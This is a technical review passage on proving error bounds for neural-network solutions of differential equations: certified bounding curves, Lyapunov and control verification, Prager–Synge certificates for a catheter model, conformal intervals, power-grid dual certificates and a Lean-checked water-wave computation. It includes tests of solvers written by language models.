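The equation's sensitivity still makes the curves harder to train. For $u'=u$, if the PINN's residual is $-\varepsilon$ throughout, the gap to the upper curve must grow to at least $\varepsilon(e^t-1)$, which equals the error bound above. If the tolerance is smaller than that, no valid upper curve exists.

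The most interesting test is $u'=t^2+u^2$ with $u(0)=0$, whose solution goes to infinity at a finite time. Tanaka and Yatabe rewrote the equation in terms of a quantity that stays finite and verified bounding curves up to $t=1.9375$, which proves that the solution is still finite there. The lower curve at that time is 14.893. Since $u'\ge u^2$, the solution must reach infinity within another $1/14.893\approx 0.067$, so it blows up between $t=1.9375$ and $t=2.005$.

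So far the method covers only single first-order ordinary differential equations. The crossing argument doesn't carry over directly to systems, where one variable can push another through its bound.

### Proving stability and near-optimal control

Engineers often want to prove that a system settles down, for example that a controlled pendulum returns to upright. A Lyapunov function $V$ provides such a proof. It is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path of the system, much as friction drains energy. For a system $x'=f(x)$ one can find it by solving

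$$\nabla V\cdot f=-\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is a chosen function that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. $V(x)$ is then the total of $\omega$ along the path that starts at $x$.

A small residual is not enough here, as Liu (2026) shows in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*. The error at $x$ is the total residual along the path from $x$. Since the path takes forever to reach the resting point, even a tiny residual can add up to infinity. Liu therefore requires the residual to shrink near the resting point, with $|r(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\omega(x)$. Adding up both sides along the path gives

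$$|\hat V(x)-V(x)|\le\varepsilon V(x),$$

so a relative bound on the residual becomes the same relative bound on the error.

A weaker condition is enough to prove stability. If $r(x)\le\varepsilon\,\omega(x)$ for some $\varepsilon$ below 1, however negative $r$ gets, the network's output is itself a valid Lyapunov function, so even an inaccurate solution of the equation can be used to prove that the system settles.

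The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation describes the lowest possible cost of controlling a system from each starting state. A network that approximately solves it also supplies a controller. Liu proves that if the residual is at most $\varepsilon$ times the state-dependent part of the running cost, the controller's total cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

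Verification programs have trouble at the resting point, where both sides of the condition vanish and every nearby point looks like a possible violation. Liu corrects the network so that its value and slope there are exactly zero. Within a distance of 0.1, the program bounds the second derivatives of the residual, which implies the condition. Further out, it checks the condition directly with α,β-CROWN. The results for an inverted pendulum, on one Nvidia H100 graphics card, were:

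| Hidden units | Lyapunov $\varepsilon$ | Time | HJB $\varepsilon$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | 23 s | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 27 s |
| 200 | $9.5\times10^{-5}$ | 32 s | $2.2\times10^{-3}$ | 28 s |
| 400 | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | 120 s | $2.2\times10^{-4}$ | 132 s |
| 800 | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ | 487 s | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | 654 s |

With 800 units, the controller's cost is at most 0.03% above the optimum. This guarantee applies only to states from which the controlled system stays inside the square of states that the program checked. Liu identifies these as the states where $\hat V$ is below a suitable level.

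### Bounding averages instead of maxima

For many PDEs, the natural stability results use the $L^2$ norm of the residual, which is the square root of the integral of its square. A narrow spike in the residual has little effect on this norm, so the norm can be small even when the largest residual is not. However, a bound on the $L^2$ norm of the error doesn't rule out a large error at a few points.

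Haugen and colleagues derive such results with explicit constants for the heat and wave equations. If the network has the correct boundary and starting values, the error is at most a constant $\beta$ times the norm of the residual. For the heat equation on the interval from 0 to 1, with diffusion rate $\kappa$,

$$\beta=\frac1\pi\left(2+\frac1{\sqrt\kappa}+\frac1\kappa\right),$$

which is 1.3 for $\kappa=1$ and 36 for $\kappa=0.01$. It doesn't depend on how long the simulation runs, because diffusion damps old errors. In the wave equation errors persist. With a wave speed of 1, $\beta$ is 3.3 for one unit of time and about 120 for 100 units. These bounds cover errors in the slope of the solution as well as in its value.

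To bound the norm, their program divides space and time into small boxes. In each box it replaces the residual with a linear approximation around the centre and integrates its square exactly. It then adds a bound on the approximation error, which it derives from the network's weights. The program works layer by layer, computing each derivative at the centre and bounding how far it can differ from that value within the box.

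*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) presents AdaQuad, an algorithm that computes both lower and upper bounds on such integrals. It multiplies bounds on the network's output over each box by the size of the box and adds up the results. For the network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) on [0, 2], a single box puts the integral between −2 and 4, and splitting at 1 puts it between 0 and 3. Splitting both halves into boxes of width $h$ gives $1.5\pm1.5h$, and the true integral is 1.5.

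AdaQuad saves work by splitting only the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty. It can also detect when a ReLU network is linear on a box and integrate it exactly there. In the example, a single split at 1 would then be enough. Gründler and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The number of boxes also grows with each round, so high precision can still take a lot of computation.

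A lower bound on the residual is useful too. If it exceeds the level a user can accept, the network has failed and has to be retrained. If only the upper bound exceeds that level, the network may be good enough and the bound too loose.

### Which bounds are safe from rounding

Learn and Verify uses INTLAB, a MATLAB toolbox for interval arithmetic, to round every endpoint outward. Its enclosures are therefore proofs, if the toolbox and the program are correct. Tanaka and Yatabe criticise earlier error bounds for PINNs because implementations of those bounds often estimated constants from sampled points and assumed that rounding errors were negligible.

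Mukherjee and colleagues certified the Van der Pol oscillator with dReal, a solver that searches a region for counterexamples by interval methods. dReal is designed to account for numerical error when it reports that none exists. Their PDE bounds and Liu's results rely on auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, which calculate in ordinary floating point without rounding outward. In double precision, rounding is very unlikely to affect a bound of 0.004, but the result is not strictly a proof.

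Rounding error is a greater risk when the residual is very small. In Liu's network with 800 units, at a distance of 0.1 from the resting point, $\omega$ is 0.01 and the Lyapunov residual must stay below $1.8\times10^{-7}$. Single precision has about seven significant digits, so the rounding errors from adding hundreds of terms could be about as large as that limit. In double precision, they would be far below it.

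Huseynov and colleagues use a standard numerical method to evaluate the integral in their bound, and they give a formula for that method's error. They call a bound fully rigorous only if the derivatives in this formula have proven limits. If a user estimates them from samples, the bound is "conditionally rigorous". The theorems behind AdaQuad and the algorithm by Haugen and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, so a program must use outward rounding for the full guarantee to hold.

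### How the cost grows

The number of variables usually has the largest effect on how much computation a bound requires. If the excess in a bound equals the width of a box, certifying to within 0.001 on a unit region takes 1,000 boxes in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. If the excess shrinks with the square of the width, as it does for Haugen and colleagues' linear approximation, it takes about 32 boxes per dimension, or 33,000 in three dimensions. Splitting only where necessary reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu calls verification in higher dimensions an open challenge, and the pendulum has only two state variables.

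The 96-variable test by Huseynov and colleagues avoids this growth because it follows a single solution from one starting point, so only time has to be divided into pieces, however many quantities the solution contains. A network that has to be correct for every starting point would also need boxes in all 96 dimensions. A surrogate that accepts a range of conductivities or shapes would need boxes in extra dimensions too, one for each adjustable parameter.

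Bounds get looser as networks get deeper. In plain interval arithmetic, each layer multiplies the width of a range by up to the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. If that sum is 3 and the activation function doesn't shrink the range, five layers widen it 243-fold, even if positive and negative weights largely cancel in the real network. The verified networks are therefore small. Tanaka and Yatabe mainly used four hidden layers of 30 units, and Liu used a single hidden layer. In Liu's tests, going from 400 to 800 units made verification four to five times slower.

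Higher derivatives require more computation for two reasons. For each unit, the chain rule has 1 term for a first derivative, 2 for a second, 5 for a third and 15 for a fourth. The number of different derivatives also rises with the number of variables, from 5 fourth derivatives for one space dimension plus time to 35 for three space dimensions plus time. Haugen and colleagues need fourth derivatives even for the heat equation, because the residual already contains second derivatives of the network and their linear approximation requires bounds on the second derivatives of the residual. A simpler rule that uses only the value at the centre of each box needs third derivatives, but its excess shrinks only in proportion to the box width, so it needs many more boxes.

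## Certificates that check one prediction at a time

Bounds computed from a network's weights cover a whole region of inputs, but computing them takes much more work as the number of inputs grows, and retraining invalidates them. A user with a single prediction needs only a bound on that prediction's error. Dovelos computes this bound from the output alone, so the same checker works for conventional solvers, neural networks and programs written by language models.

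In the test problem, a metal electrode 3 mm long and 1.25 mm in radius touches heart muscle under blood, inside a grounded box whose walls are 50 mm away. Muscle dies where the electric field exceeds a threshold, and engineers want to know the impedance and the extent of the damage. To assess the damage, Dovelos divides the tissue into rings, called tiles, with a cross-section 0.25 mm square, and compares the root-mean-square field in each with a threshold of 700 V/cm.

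### Bounding a resistance with two wrong guesses

For example, consider a circuit in which a 1-ohm resistor connects a 1-volt source to a junction, and two 2-ohm resistors in parallel connect the junction to ground. The total resistance is 2 ohms and the junction is at 0.5 volts. The current is 0.5 amperes through the 1-ohm resistor and 0.25 amperes through each 2-ohm resistor.

Suppose we don't know this and guess that the junction is at 0.6 volts. Ohm's law then gives currents of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which don't balance at the junction, and a total power of 0.52 watts. Next we guess currents of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These balance, but no junction voltage could produce them. Their total power is 0.51 watts.

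Both guesses are wrong, but together they show that the resistance $R$ lies between 1.92 and 2.04 ohms. Among all voltages with the right values at the source and the ground, the true ones dissipate the least power, so $1/R\le0.52$. Among all balanced currents with the same total, the true ones also dissipate the least, so $0.5^2R\le0.51$. These bounds don't require solving the circuit, and they hold no matter where the guesses came from.

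The certificate for the catheter again contains a potential $v$ with exactly the prescribed values on the electrode and the ground, and a current $F$ that conserves charge exactly and doesn't cross insulating walls. Dovelos calls such fields admissible.

### The Prager–Synge sphere

The two fields also limit the error of the field itself. Write $J=\sigma\nabla u$ for the true current, leaving out the minus sign of the physical one, and measure currents by

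$$\lVert X\rVert^2=\int\frac{|X|^2}{\sigma},$$

which is the power they dissipate. The error of the potential's current is $\sigma\nabla v-J$, and $J-F$ is the difference between the true current and the certificate's. Their inner product is

$$\int\frac{(\sigma\nabla v-J)\cdot(J-F)}{\sigma}=\int\nabla(v-u)\cdot(J-F).$$

Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into two terms, and both vanish. The volume term contains the divergence of $J-F$, which is zero because both currents conserve charge. The boundary term is zero on the electrode and the ground because $v=u$ there, and on insulating walls because neither current crosses them. The two differences are therefore perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

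$$\lVert\sigma\nabla v-J\rVert^2+\lVert J-F\rVert^2=\lVert\sigma\nabla v-F\rVert^2=\eta^2 .$$

In the circuit, the three squared distances are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03.

The right-hand side contains only the two fields in the certificate, so anyone can compute $\eta$. The true current is the right-angled corner of a triangle whose longest side joins $\sigma\nabla v$ to $F$, so it lies on a sphere with that side as its diameter. The sphere has centre $c=(\sigma\nabla v+F)/2$ and radius $\eta/2$. William Prager and John Synge published this result in 1947 for problems in elasticity. Bertrand and Boffi (2019) point out in *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation* that the result gives an error bound with a constant of one, so there is no stability constant to work out.

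Some quantities get much tighter bounds than others. The relative width of the impedance interval is about $(\eta/\lVert c\rVert)^2$, so a field accurate to one part in ten thousand determines the impedance to about one part in a hundred million. In a tile of volume $|\omega|$ and conductivity $\sigma$, the root-mean-square field can differ from the value computed from $c$ by up to $\eta/(2\sqrt{\sigma|\omega|})$. This bound allows for the whole error being in that tile, so small tiles get wide intervals.

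With Dovelos's own solver, the certificate bounds the impedance between 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 ohms. At 1,000 volts, it proves that the damage reaches a depth of 3.50 mm on the axis and is no deeper than 3.75 mm anywhere, at the resolution of the tiles. Five of the 768 tiles remain undecided. The test uses each tile's average, so a tile proven to be spared can still contain points above the threshold, and these bounds can't show that a nearby structure is safe.

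One set of certificates can also cover a range of conductivities. Neither admissibility requirement involves the conductivity, so a weighted average of two certificates is another valid certificate. Dovelos combines 17 certificates this way to prove that the depth is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm for every blood-to-tissue conductivity ratio from 1.7 to 3.75.

This helps explain disagreements between models. For a two-electrode catheter at 500 volts, Dovelos proves a depth of 2.75–3.00 mm over the same range, while a published model by Meckes and colleagues predicts 2.28 mm. The difference can't come from numerical error in Dovelos's calculation or from a constant conductivity ratio in that range. It may come from the catheter's orientation or electrode radius, which Dovelos had to assume.

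### How the checker works

The certificate describes the current by a stream function $\psi$, because a solver that only makes an error small can't enforce charge conservation exactly. The flow through any edge is proportional to the difference between the values of $\psi$ at its two ends. These differences add up to zero around a closed cell for any choice of $\psi$, so the current always conserves charge. Keeping $\psi$ constant along an insulating wall stops current from crossing it.

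The checker first compares the grid and the boundary values with the specification. It requires exact equality, and in tests a change of $10^{-9}$ in one boundary value led to rejection. It then integrates the fields with 256-bit ball arithmetic, which makes the bounds proofs that include rounding error. A run ends in one of five ways:

- **Crashed:** the program produces no valid output.
- **Rejected:** the certificate violates the specification, so no bounds follow.
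- **Refuted:** the impedance that the program reports lies outside the proven interval.
- **Unsupported:** the reported impedance lies inside the interval, but the interval is too wide to prove it to 0.1%.
- **Certified:** the interval proves the reported impedance to 0.1%.

An unsupported value may still be correct. It may come from a rough solution of the right equations or an accurate solution of the wrong ones, and a wide interval doesn't show which.

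Many solvers return only a potential $v$. Dovelos completes their certificates with an adapter, a program that finds the charge-conserving current closest to $\sigma\nabla v$. The adapter does not need to be trusted, because a bad current only widens the bounds. But it is in effect a second solver, and takes about as long as the first. It finds a nearly optimal current from any admissible potential, even one that is zero everywhere away from the boundary. The upper bound on the impedance therefore comes from the adapter, and only the lower bound and $\eta$ test the original solver.

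The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's solver share the code that determines which grid points lie on which boundary, so the checker might not detect an error in that code. As a partial safeguard, Dovelos computed both fields with the finite-element package FEniCSx, and the resulting certificate received identical bounds on the same grid.

### Bugs that pass a mesh convergence study

Engineers usually check a solver with a mesh convergence study, in which they solve the problem on successively finer grids and see whether the answer converges. A standard formula, the grid convergence index, estimates an error band from the last few changes in the answer. The study compares the solver only with itself, so a solver that solves the wrong equations can pass.

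Dovelos made five one-line changes to a correct solver. Each version converged and passed the study, although the true impedance is 93.95 ohms:

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | rejected |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | refuted (88.62–93.98) |
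| Factor for rotational symmetry missing | 0.393 | refuted (40.34–93.98) |
| Factor $2\pi$ missing from the current | 590.0 | refuted (93.90–93.98) |

The first bug is the hardest to notice because the answer is off by only 0.2%. Comparing the boundary values catches it before the checker computes any bounds.

The result can depend on who computes the current. In Dovelos's companion paper, a solver with swapped conductivities also supplied its own current, fitted with the wrong values. This widened the interval to 88.6–220.9 ohms, which contained the false claim of 136.8 ohms, so the claim was found unsupported instead of refuted.

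A mesh study can also give a wrong range when the equations are right. On grids that were uniform near the electrode, it put the field in the tile at the electrode's edge between 5,690 and 5,727 V/cm, but the true value is between 5,664 and 5,675. The changes between grids were growing, so the user should not have applied the formula. The certificate on the finest of these grids gave a range of 3,306 to 8,027, which contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. With grids refined properly around the corners, the study's estimates for single tiles were much more precise than the certificate's bounds, which were about ±0.3% at the edge and ±7% deep in the tissue.

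### Solvers written by language models

Dovelos gave the specification to two language models and ran the programs they wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct solver in 88 lines. The solver reported 93.90 ohms, which the checker certified to 0.1%. Dovelos used this program for the bug tests above.

The other two programs came from Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. One ended with a singular system of equations and no valid potential, yet its exit code indicated success. The other set the boundary values correctly but never passed them to the equations, so the potential was zero at every point the solver computed. The resulting impedance was too small by a factor of 1.5 million but changed smoothly as the grid got finer, so it passed the mesh study. The checker gave an interval from 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms and left the claim unsupported. Three programs are too few to estimate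 how often this happens.

A larger study suggests that such errors are common. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked language models to write input files for MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. For three models, 41–60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested; for the newer GPT-6 Sol, 68% did. MOOSE files list the terms of the equations one by one, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with an expert's version without running a simulation.

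Unlike an error bound, that comparison can show which term is missing or wrong, but it doesn't limit the numerical error. In a subset that Song and colleagues solved, 6 of 48 outputs whose files passed every check still differed from the reference solution by more than 1%.

### Surrogates inside and outside their training range

The ablation surrogate from the background section produces a certificate with every prediction. Its stored patterns satisfy the boundary conditions and conserve charge, and so does any combination of them, so the network only has to set the coefficients. A second version takes the electrode length as another input, combines 12 patterns for each field, and was trained on 64 solver runs.

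Dovelos compared the certificates with conformal intervals for both surrogates. To build a 90% conformal interval, one computes the prediction errors on $n$ held-out cases, sorts them, and uses the $k$-th smallest as the half-width, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the interval contains its true value with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

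| Surrogate and tests | Width of certified interval, relative to the impedance | Certified interval contains the truth | Conformal interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside training range | up to 0.0021% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One input, outside | 0.8–15% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs, inside | up to 0.0019% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 0.27–25% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

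Inside the training range, the two methods gave intervals of similar width. Outside that range, the conformal intervals missed all 14 true values, because the errors were at least nine times the calibrated half-width. The certified intervals widened as the predictions got worse, so a user could see which predictions to discard. They were also wider than necessary, since the impedance computed from the predicted potential was never off by more than 2.8%.

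This failure is consistent with conformal theory, which gives no useful guarantee for such inputs. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) uses a result that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, as here, so the lower bound on coverage is 90% minus 100%, or −10%, which is no guarantee at all. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) also warns that new operating conditions can invalidate its coverage.

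Even on familiar inputs, the guarantee holds only on average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how far it can be strengthened without assumptions about the data. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between sets. For the 20 calibration cases that Dovelos used with the first surrogate, the formula gives a mean coverage of 90.5% and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. When the prediction is a whole field, Stent and Boullé's method guarantees only that the band contains the truth over a chosen fraction of the region.

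Conformal intervals do have practical advantages. They need no governing equation and no second field, and they work for any quantity with measured examples.

A tight certificate for the impedance doesn't guarantee a useful map of the damage. With two inputs, the surrogate's certificates bounded the depth from both sides in only 6 of 12 tests inside the training range, because every tile's bound uses the error of the whole field. The first surrogate also predicted the impedance directly, as a separate output. This prediction was less accurate than the value computed from the surrogate's fields, and the checker refuted it at every test point.

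### Why small errors first gave useless bounds

A Fourier neural operator is more flexible than the reduced surrogates, which can produce only combinations of a few stored patterns. It maps whole fields to whole fields, and each layer adjusts the strengths of a limited number of spatial frequencies, called Fourier modes. Dovelos trained one with 2.6 million parameters to predict the potential and the stream function at every point of the checker's grid.

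On a test inside the training range, its median error in the potential was 0.36 millivolts, with the electrode at 1 volt. But in all 12 such tests, the certified interval was at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

The cause is the grid. The potential changes very steeply where the electrode meets its insulating shaft, so the grid lines there are as little as 1 nanometre apart. On a rectangular grid each line runs across the whole region, which creates thousands of extremely thin cells far from the corners. Across most of them the true potential changes by less than a microvolt. If the network's error differs by 0.1 millivolts between the two sides of a cell 1 nanometre thick, the predicted field there contains a false component of

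$$\frac{10^{-4}\text{ V}}{10^{-9}\text{ m}}=10^5\text{ V/m}.$$

The bound depends on the square of this field. The network has the same problem as the rippled spring motion in the background section, which had an accurate position but a badly wrong slope.

Dovelos then made a series of changes, with these results for the 12 tests inside the training range:

| Version of the operator | Width of certified interval, relative to the impedance | Tests below 1% |
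|---|---|---|
| Checker's grid, loss based on errors at grid points | 1,000–3,500 times | 0 |
| Checker's grid, loss based on energy | 110–220 times | 0 |
| First version with output moved to a triangle mesh, no retraining | 2.8–5.1% | 0 |
| Triangle mesh, energy loss | 0.89–1.37% | 5 |
| Triangle mesh, energy loss, twice as many modes in each direction | 0.57–0.84% | 12 |

Switching to a triangular mesh helped most. The triangles can be tiny at the corners and grow in every direction away from them, so there are no long thin cells. The network's predictions at the grid points stayed the same, but interpolating them onto the triangles removed most of the false fields. The checker then evaluated the result on its own grid as before.

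The energy loss measures the error in the fields' slopes, weighted by the power they represent. On the triangle mesh, it equals $(\eta/\lVert c\rVert)^2$ apart from a tiny constant, so training directly narrows the certified interval. Doubling or quadrupling the number of training solutions barely changed the widths. With the largest training set, doubling the number of modes in each direction brought the width below 1% in every test.

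Outside the training range, no version of the operator had an interval narrower than 1%, although every interval contained the true value. Dovelos trained each version only once, and tried more data and more modes only after seeing the first trained operator's results on the same tests. The improvement is large, but the exact widths could differ in another run.

### Prediction and checking times

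A reduced surrogate makes a prediction in about a millisecond, and the check takes about a second. For the Fourier operator on the triangle mesh, the prediction takes 0.27 seconds and the check takes 1.1 seconds. FEniCSx computes both fields on the same mesh in 0.7 seconds, so for a problem this small the check uses up most of the time that a network could save. The certified interval from FEniCSx is also 200,000–300,000 times narrower.

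These checks use a double-precision program that is faster than the 256-bit version, keeps a proven bound on its rounding errors and adds about 600 lines to the trusted code. On the main grid in Dovelos's companion paper, it took 1.09 seconds, compared with 17.8 for the 256-bit version and 9.5 for the solver. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells, while solving time grows faster. With 6.3 million grid values, the check took 13 seconds and the solver took 333.

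### The same idea for power grids

In some problems, checking a certificate takes almost no time. Operators of a power grid have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, a task called economic dispatch. It is a linear program, which means minimising a cost $c^\top x$ subject to rules $Ax\ge b$. Its partner, or dual, problem is to maximise $b^\top y$ subject to $A^\top y=c$ and $y\ge0$. For any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy these rules,

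$$b^\top y\le(Ax)^\top y=x^\top A^\top y=c^\top x .$$

So $y$ proves that no dispatch can cost less than $b^\top y$, just as the balanced currents bounded the resistance of the circuit. The gap between $b^\top y$ and the cost of $x$ bounds how far that cost is above the minimum.

In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) trained one network to predict $x$ and another to predict $y$. Output layers make both predictions satisfy their rules, and training minimizes the gap. If the gap for a case exceeds the user's tolerance, a conventional solver handles that case. *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* (2022) describes an earlier system that also combined a fast learned model with slower ones, and used rigorous error estimates to decide when to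 improve the models.

On a model of the European grid with 1,445 generators, the conventional solver would take 711 seconds for 240,000 cases, assuming the work divided perfectly among 24 processors. The networks took 0.64 seconds. With a guaranteed gap of at most 2%, the combined system was about 1,100 times faster than the solver. That is roughly the ratio of those two times, so the system hardly ever used the solver. With a 1% limit it was 925 times faster, and with a 0.5% limit only 64–82 times faster, depending on the training loss.

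The model allows power lines to be overloaded at a high penalty, which Klamkin and colleagues include in the cost. A certified dispatch can therefore still overload a line slightly if the penalty fits within the tolerance.

### Where the second field comes from

The catheter method depends on having a current that conserves charge exactly. If a solver or network doesn't supply one, the adapter has to compute it. Another approach is to allow a current $y$ that conserves charge only approximately and add a penalty to the bound:

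$$\lVert\sigma\nabla(v-u)\rVert\le\lVert\sigma\nabla v-y\rVert+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}}\left(\int|\nabla\cdot y|^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the shape of the region and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest conductivity. Such a bound is called an error majorant. *Astral* (2024) describes networks that output extra fields like $y$ and are trained with the majorant as the loss.

Dovelos tried this bound with the current that takes the least computation, which averages $\sigma\nabla v$ between neighbouring cells. Even for the accurate solver's solution, the penalty was about 30,000 times the true field. Almost all of it came from two cells 1 nanometre wide at the edge of the electrode. A trained or optimised current would reduce the penalty, but only an exactly conserving one removes it.

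In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) avoid the second field. They extend the residual to a simpler region that contains the original one, where a fast solver can turn it into an upper bound on the error. For a lower bound, they use a simpler region inside the original. The method also covers parabolic equations, such as the equation for heat flow over time.

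Dovelos's study covers a single linear, steady problem with rotational symmetry. The symmetry only saves computation, though a three-dimensional version would need a different format for the current. The sphere argument requires the equation to be linear and steady, but a related argument works if the conductivity rises with the field, because the true solution still minimises a convex energy. *The Numerical Solution in the Sense of Prager&Synge* (2024) notes, however, that the standard method doesn't apply to the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations, which most flow simulations solve.

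## From a neural candidate to a machine-checked theorem

Many equations of fluid mechanics are too nonlinear for the Prager–Synge argument. A network can still help to prove a theorem about their solutions, but only by finding an approximate solution. A program replaces this candidate with an explicit formula, such as a sum of cosines with fixed coefficients, and the rest of the proof doesn't use the network's weights. Interval arithmetic bounds the formula's residual everywhere, and a proof assistant checks the mathematical steps from the computed numbers to the theorem. If the approximation is bad, the proof fails rather than establishing something false.

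In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) completed all these stages for one water wave. To their knowledge, nobody had completed all of them before.

### Finding the wave

They looked for waves that travel across infinitely deep water without changing shape, under gravity and surface tension. The unknowns are the height $y(u)$ of the surface over one period and the speed of the wave. Without surface tension, the equation is

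$$\mu\,Hy'=y+y\,Hy'+H(yy'),$$

where $\mu$ is the squared speed in suitable units. The Hilbert transform $H$ turns $\cos ku$ into $\sin ku$ and $\sin ku$ into $-\cos ku$. To compute it at one point, a program needs the whole wave. Surface tension, with strength $\beta$, adds terms that contain square roots and quotients of the slopes.

For very small waves the products are negligible, and $\cos ku$ travels with $\mu=1/k+\beta k$. At $\beta=0.5$, $\mu$ is 1.5 for both $k=1$ and $k=2$, so ripples of two different lengths can travel together. These combinations are called Wilton ripples. In tall waves the nonlinear terms link the two components, and the formula no longer applies.

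Shavit and colleagues trained a PINN, made of three small networks, without any solved examples. The networks take $\cos u$ as input instead of $u$, which makes the wave periodic and symmetric whatever the weights are. Training adjusts the wave's speed along with its shape. A penalty fixes the height, because the PINN could otherwise converge to flat water, which satisfies the equation exactly.

The method first reproduced three known families of waves: one with gravity alone, one with surface tension alone, and the Wilton ripples. Starting from a tall Wilton ripple, Shavit and colleagues then let the surface tension vary as well, and found shapes with a dip in the middle of the crest and a sharp trough, which they believe nobody had computed before. They chose one tall wave, with $\beta\approx0.248$, for certification.

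### A residual bound between the sample points

After the first round of training, the largest residual at the sampled points was $1.5\times10^{-7}$. Shavit and colleagues then trained further networks, each of which learned a small correction aimed at the residual that remained. They converted the result to the cosine sum

$$y(u)=\frac{a_0}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{150}a_k\cos ku$$

and adjusted its coefficients with Newton's method. The largest sampled residual was now $2.0\times10^{-14}$, close to the limit that rounding sets in double precision. A computer stores each coefficient as a binary fraction, which is an exact rational number, so the certificate is about one precisely defined curve.

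A program written in the language Julia, with the ball-arithmetic library Arb, then bounded the residual over the whole period. Derivatives, products and Hilbert transforms of a finite cosine sum follow exact rules for the coefficients. The surface-tension terms are harder because they divide by

$$D(u)=\sqrt{y'^2+(1+Hy')^2},$$

and the quotients generally contain infinitely many frequencies. The program evaluates them on a grid of two million points and adds a proven limit on the error from the missing frequencies. Before dividing, it proves that $D$ is at least 0.3446 everywhere, since a zero between two grid points would make the quotient infinite.

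Taylor's theorem covers the gaps. If $U_m$ bounds the $m$-th derivative of the residual $R$ at a grid point, $C$ bounds the seventh derivative everywhere, and $h$ is the grid spacing, then up to the next grid point

$$|R(u)|\le\sum_{m=0}^{6}\frac{U_mh^m}{m!}+\frac{C\,h^7}{7!}.$$

Here $h$ is about $3\times10^{-6}$, so $h^7/7!$ is about $6\times10^{-43}$. Even a bound as crude as $C=10^{28}$ would add only $6\times10^{-15}$. The program therefore needs precise derivatives only at the grid points, where it can compute them.

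The residual is at most $1.78\times10^{-13}$ at every point of the wave. This bound is about nine times the largest sampled value, mostly because it allows for uncertainty in the calculation. The run took an estimated 2 hours and 50 minutes on a server, with eight programs running in parallel for most of that time.

### What Lean checks and what it assumes

The Lean theorem about this wave depends on two numerical assumptions: $D$ stays above its stated minimum, and the residual stays below its stated bound over one period. Lean uses these assumptions and the wave's periodicity to prove that the residual bound holds on the whole line. It also checks that the exact fractions from the Julia program agree with the rounded figures in the paper.

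This is a short deduction. Most of the formal work is in a general library that proves the mathematics behind the calculation, including how the Hilbert transform acts on cosines, how large the error from missing frequencies can be, and how Taylor bounds extend from grid points to the gaps. Other certificates can reuse the library. But Lean doesn't check that the Julia program applies these results correctly, so the trust boundary runs between the numerics and the deductions:

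| Part | What it supplies | Does the theorem depend on it being right? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and Newton's method | The coefficients of the wave | No |
| Julia program and Arb | The two numerical bounds | Yes |
| Lean definitions | The equation and the wave in formal terms | Yes |
| Lean proofs | The steps from the bounds to the theorem | Lean's core checks them and must itself be correct |

A large language model helped substantially with both the Julia program and the Lean proofs. Shavit and colleagues write that the result doesn't depend on the model's reliability. This is true of the Lean proofs, because Lean's core rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, but it is less clear for the Julia program. Arb encloses the rounding error of each operation, but a program that left out a term of the equation could still produce a false bound, which Lean would accept as an assumption. The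 program has hundreds of lines, and Shavit and colleagues consider it too delicate for ordinary peer review to audit line by line.

A person also needs to read the definitions. For example, the Lean version of the residual has the opposite sign from the one in the paper's main equation, and a separate file contains a proof that they otherwise match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues more generally that when AI translates a proof into Lean, a successful check doesn't guarantee that the natural-language original is correct.

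### From a small residual to an exact solution

Shavit and colleagues point out that the certificate doesn't prove that an exact wave exists near the formula. A residual can be tiny even when there is no solution. For example, the guess $x=0$ has a residual of $10^{-13}$ in the equation $x^2+10^{-13}=0$, which has no real solution.

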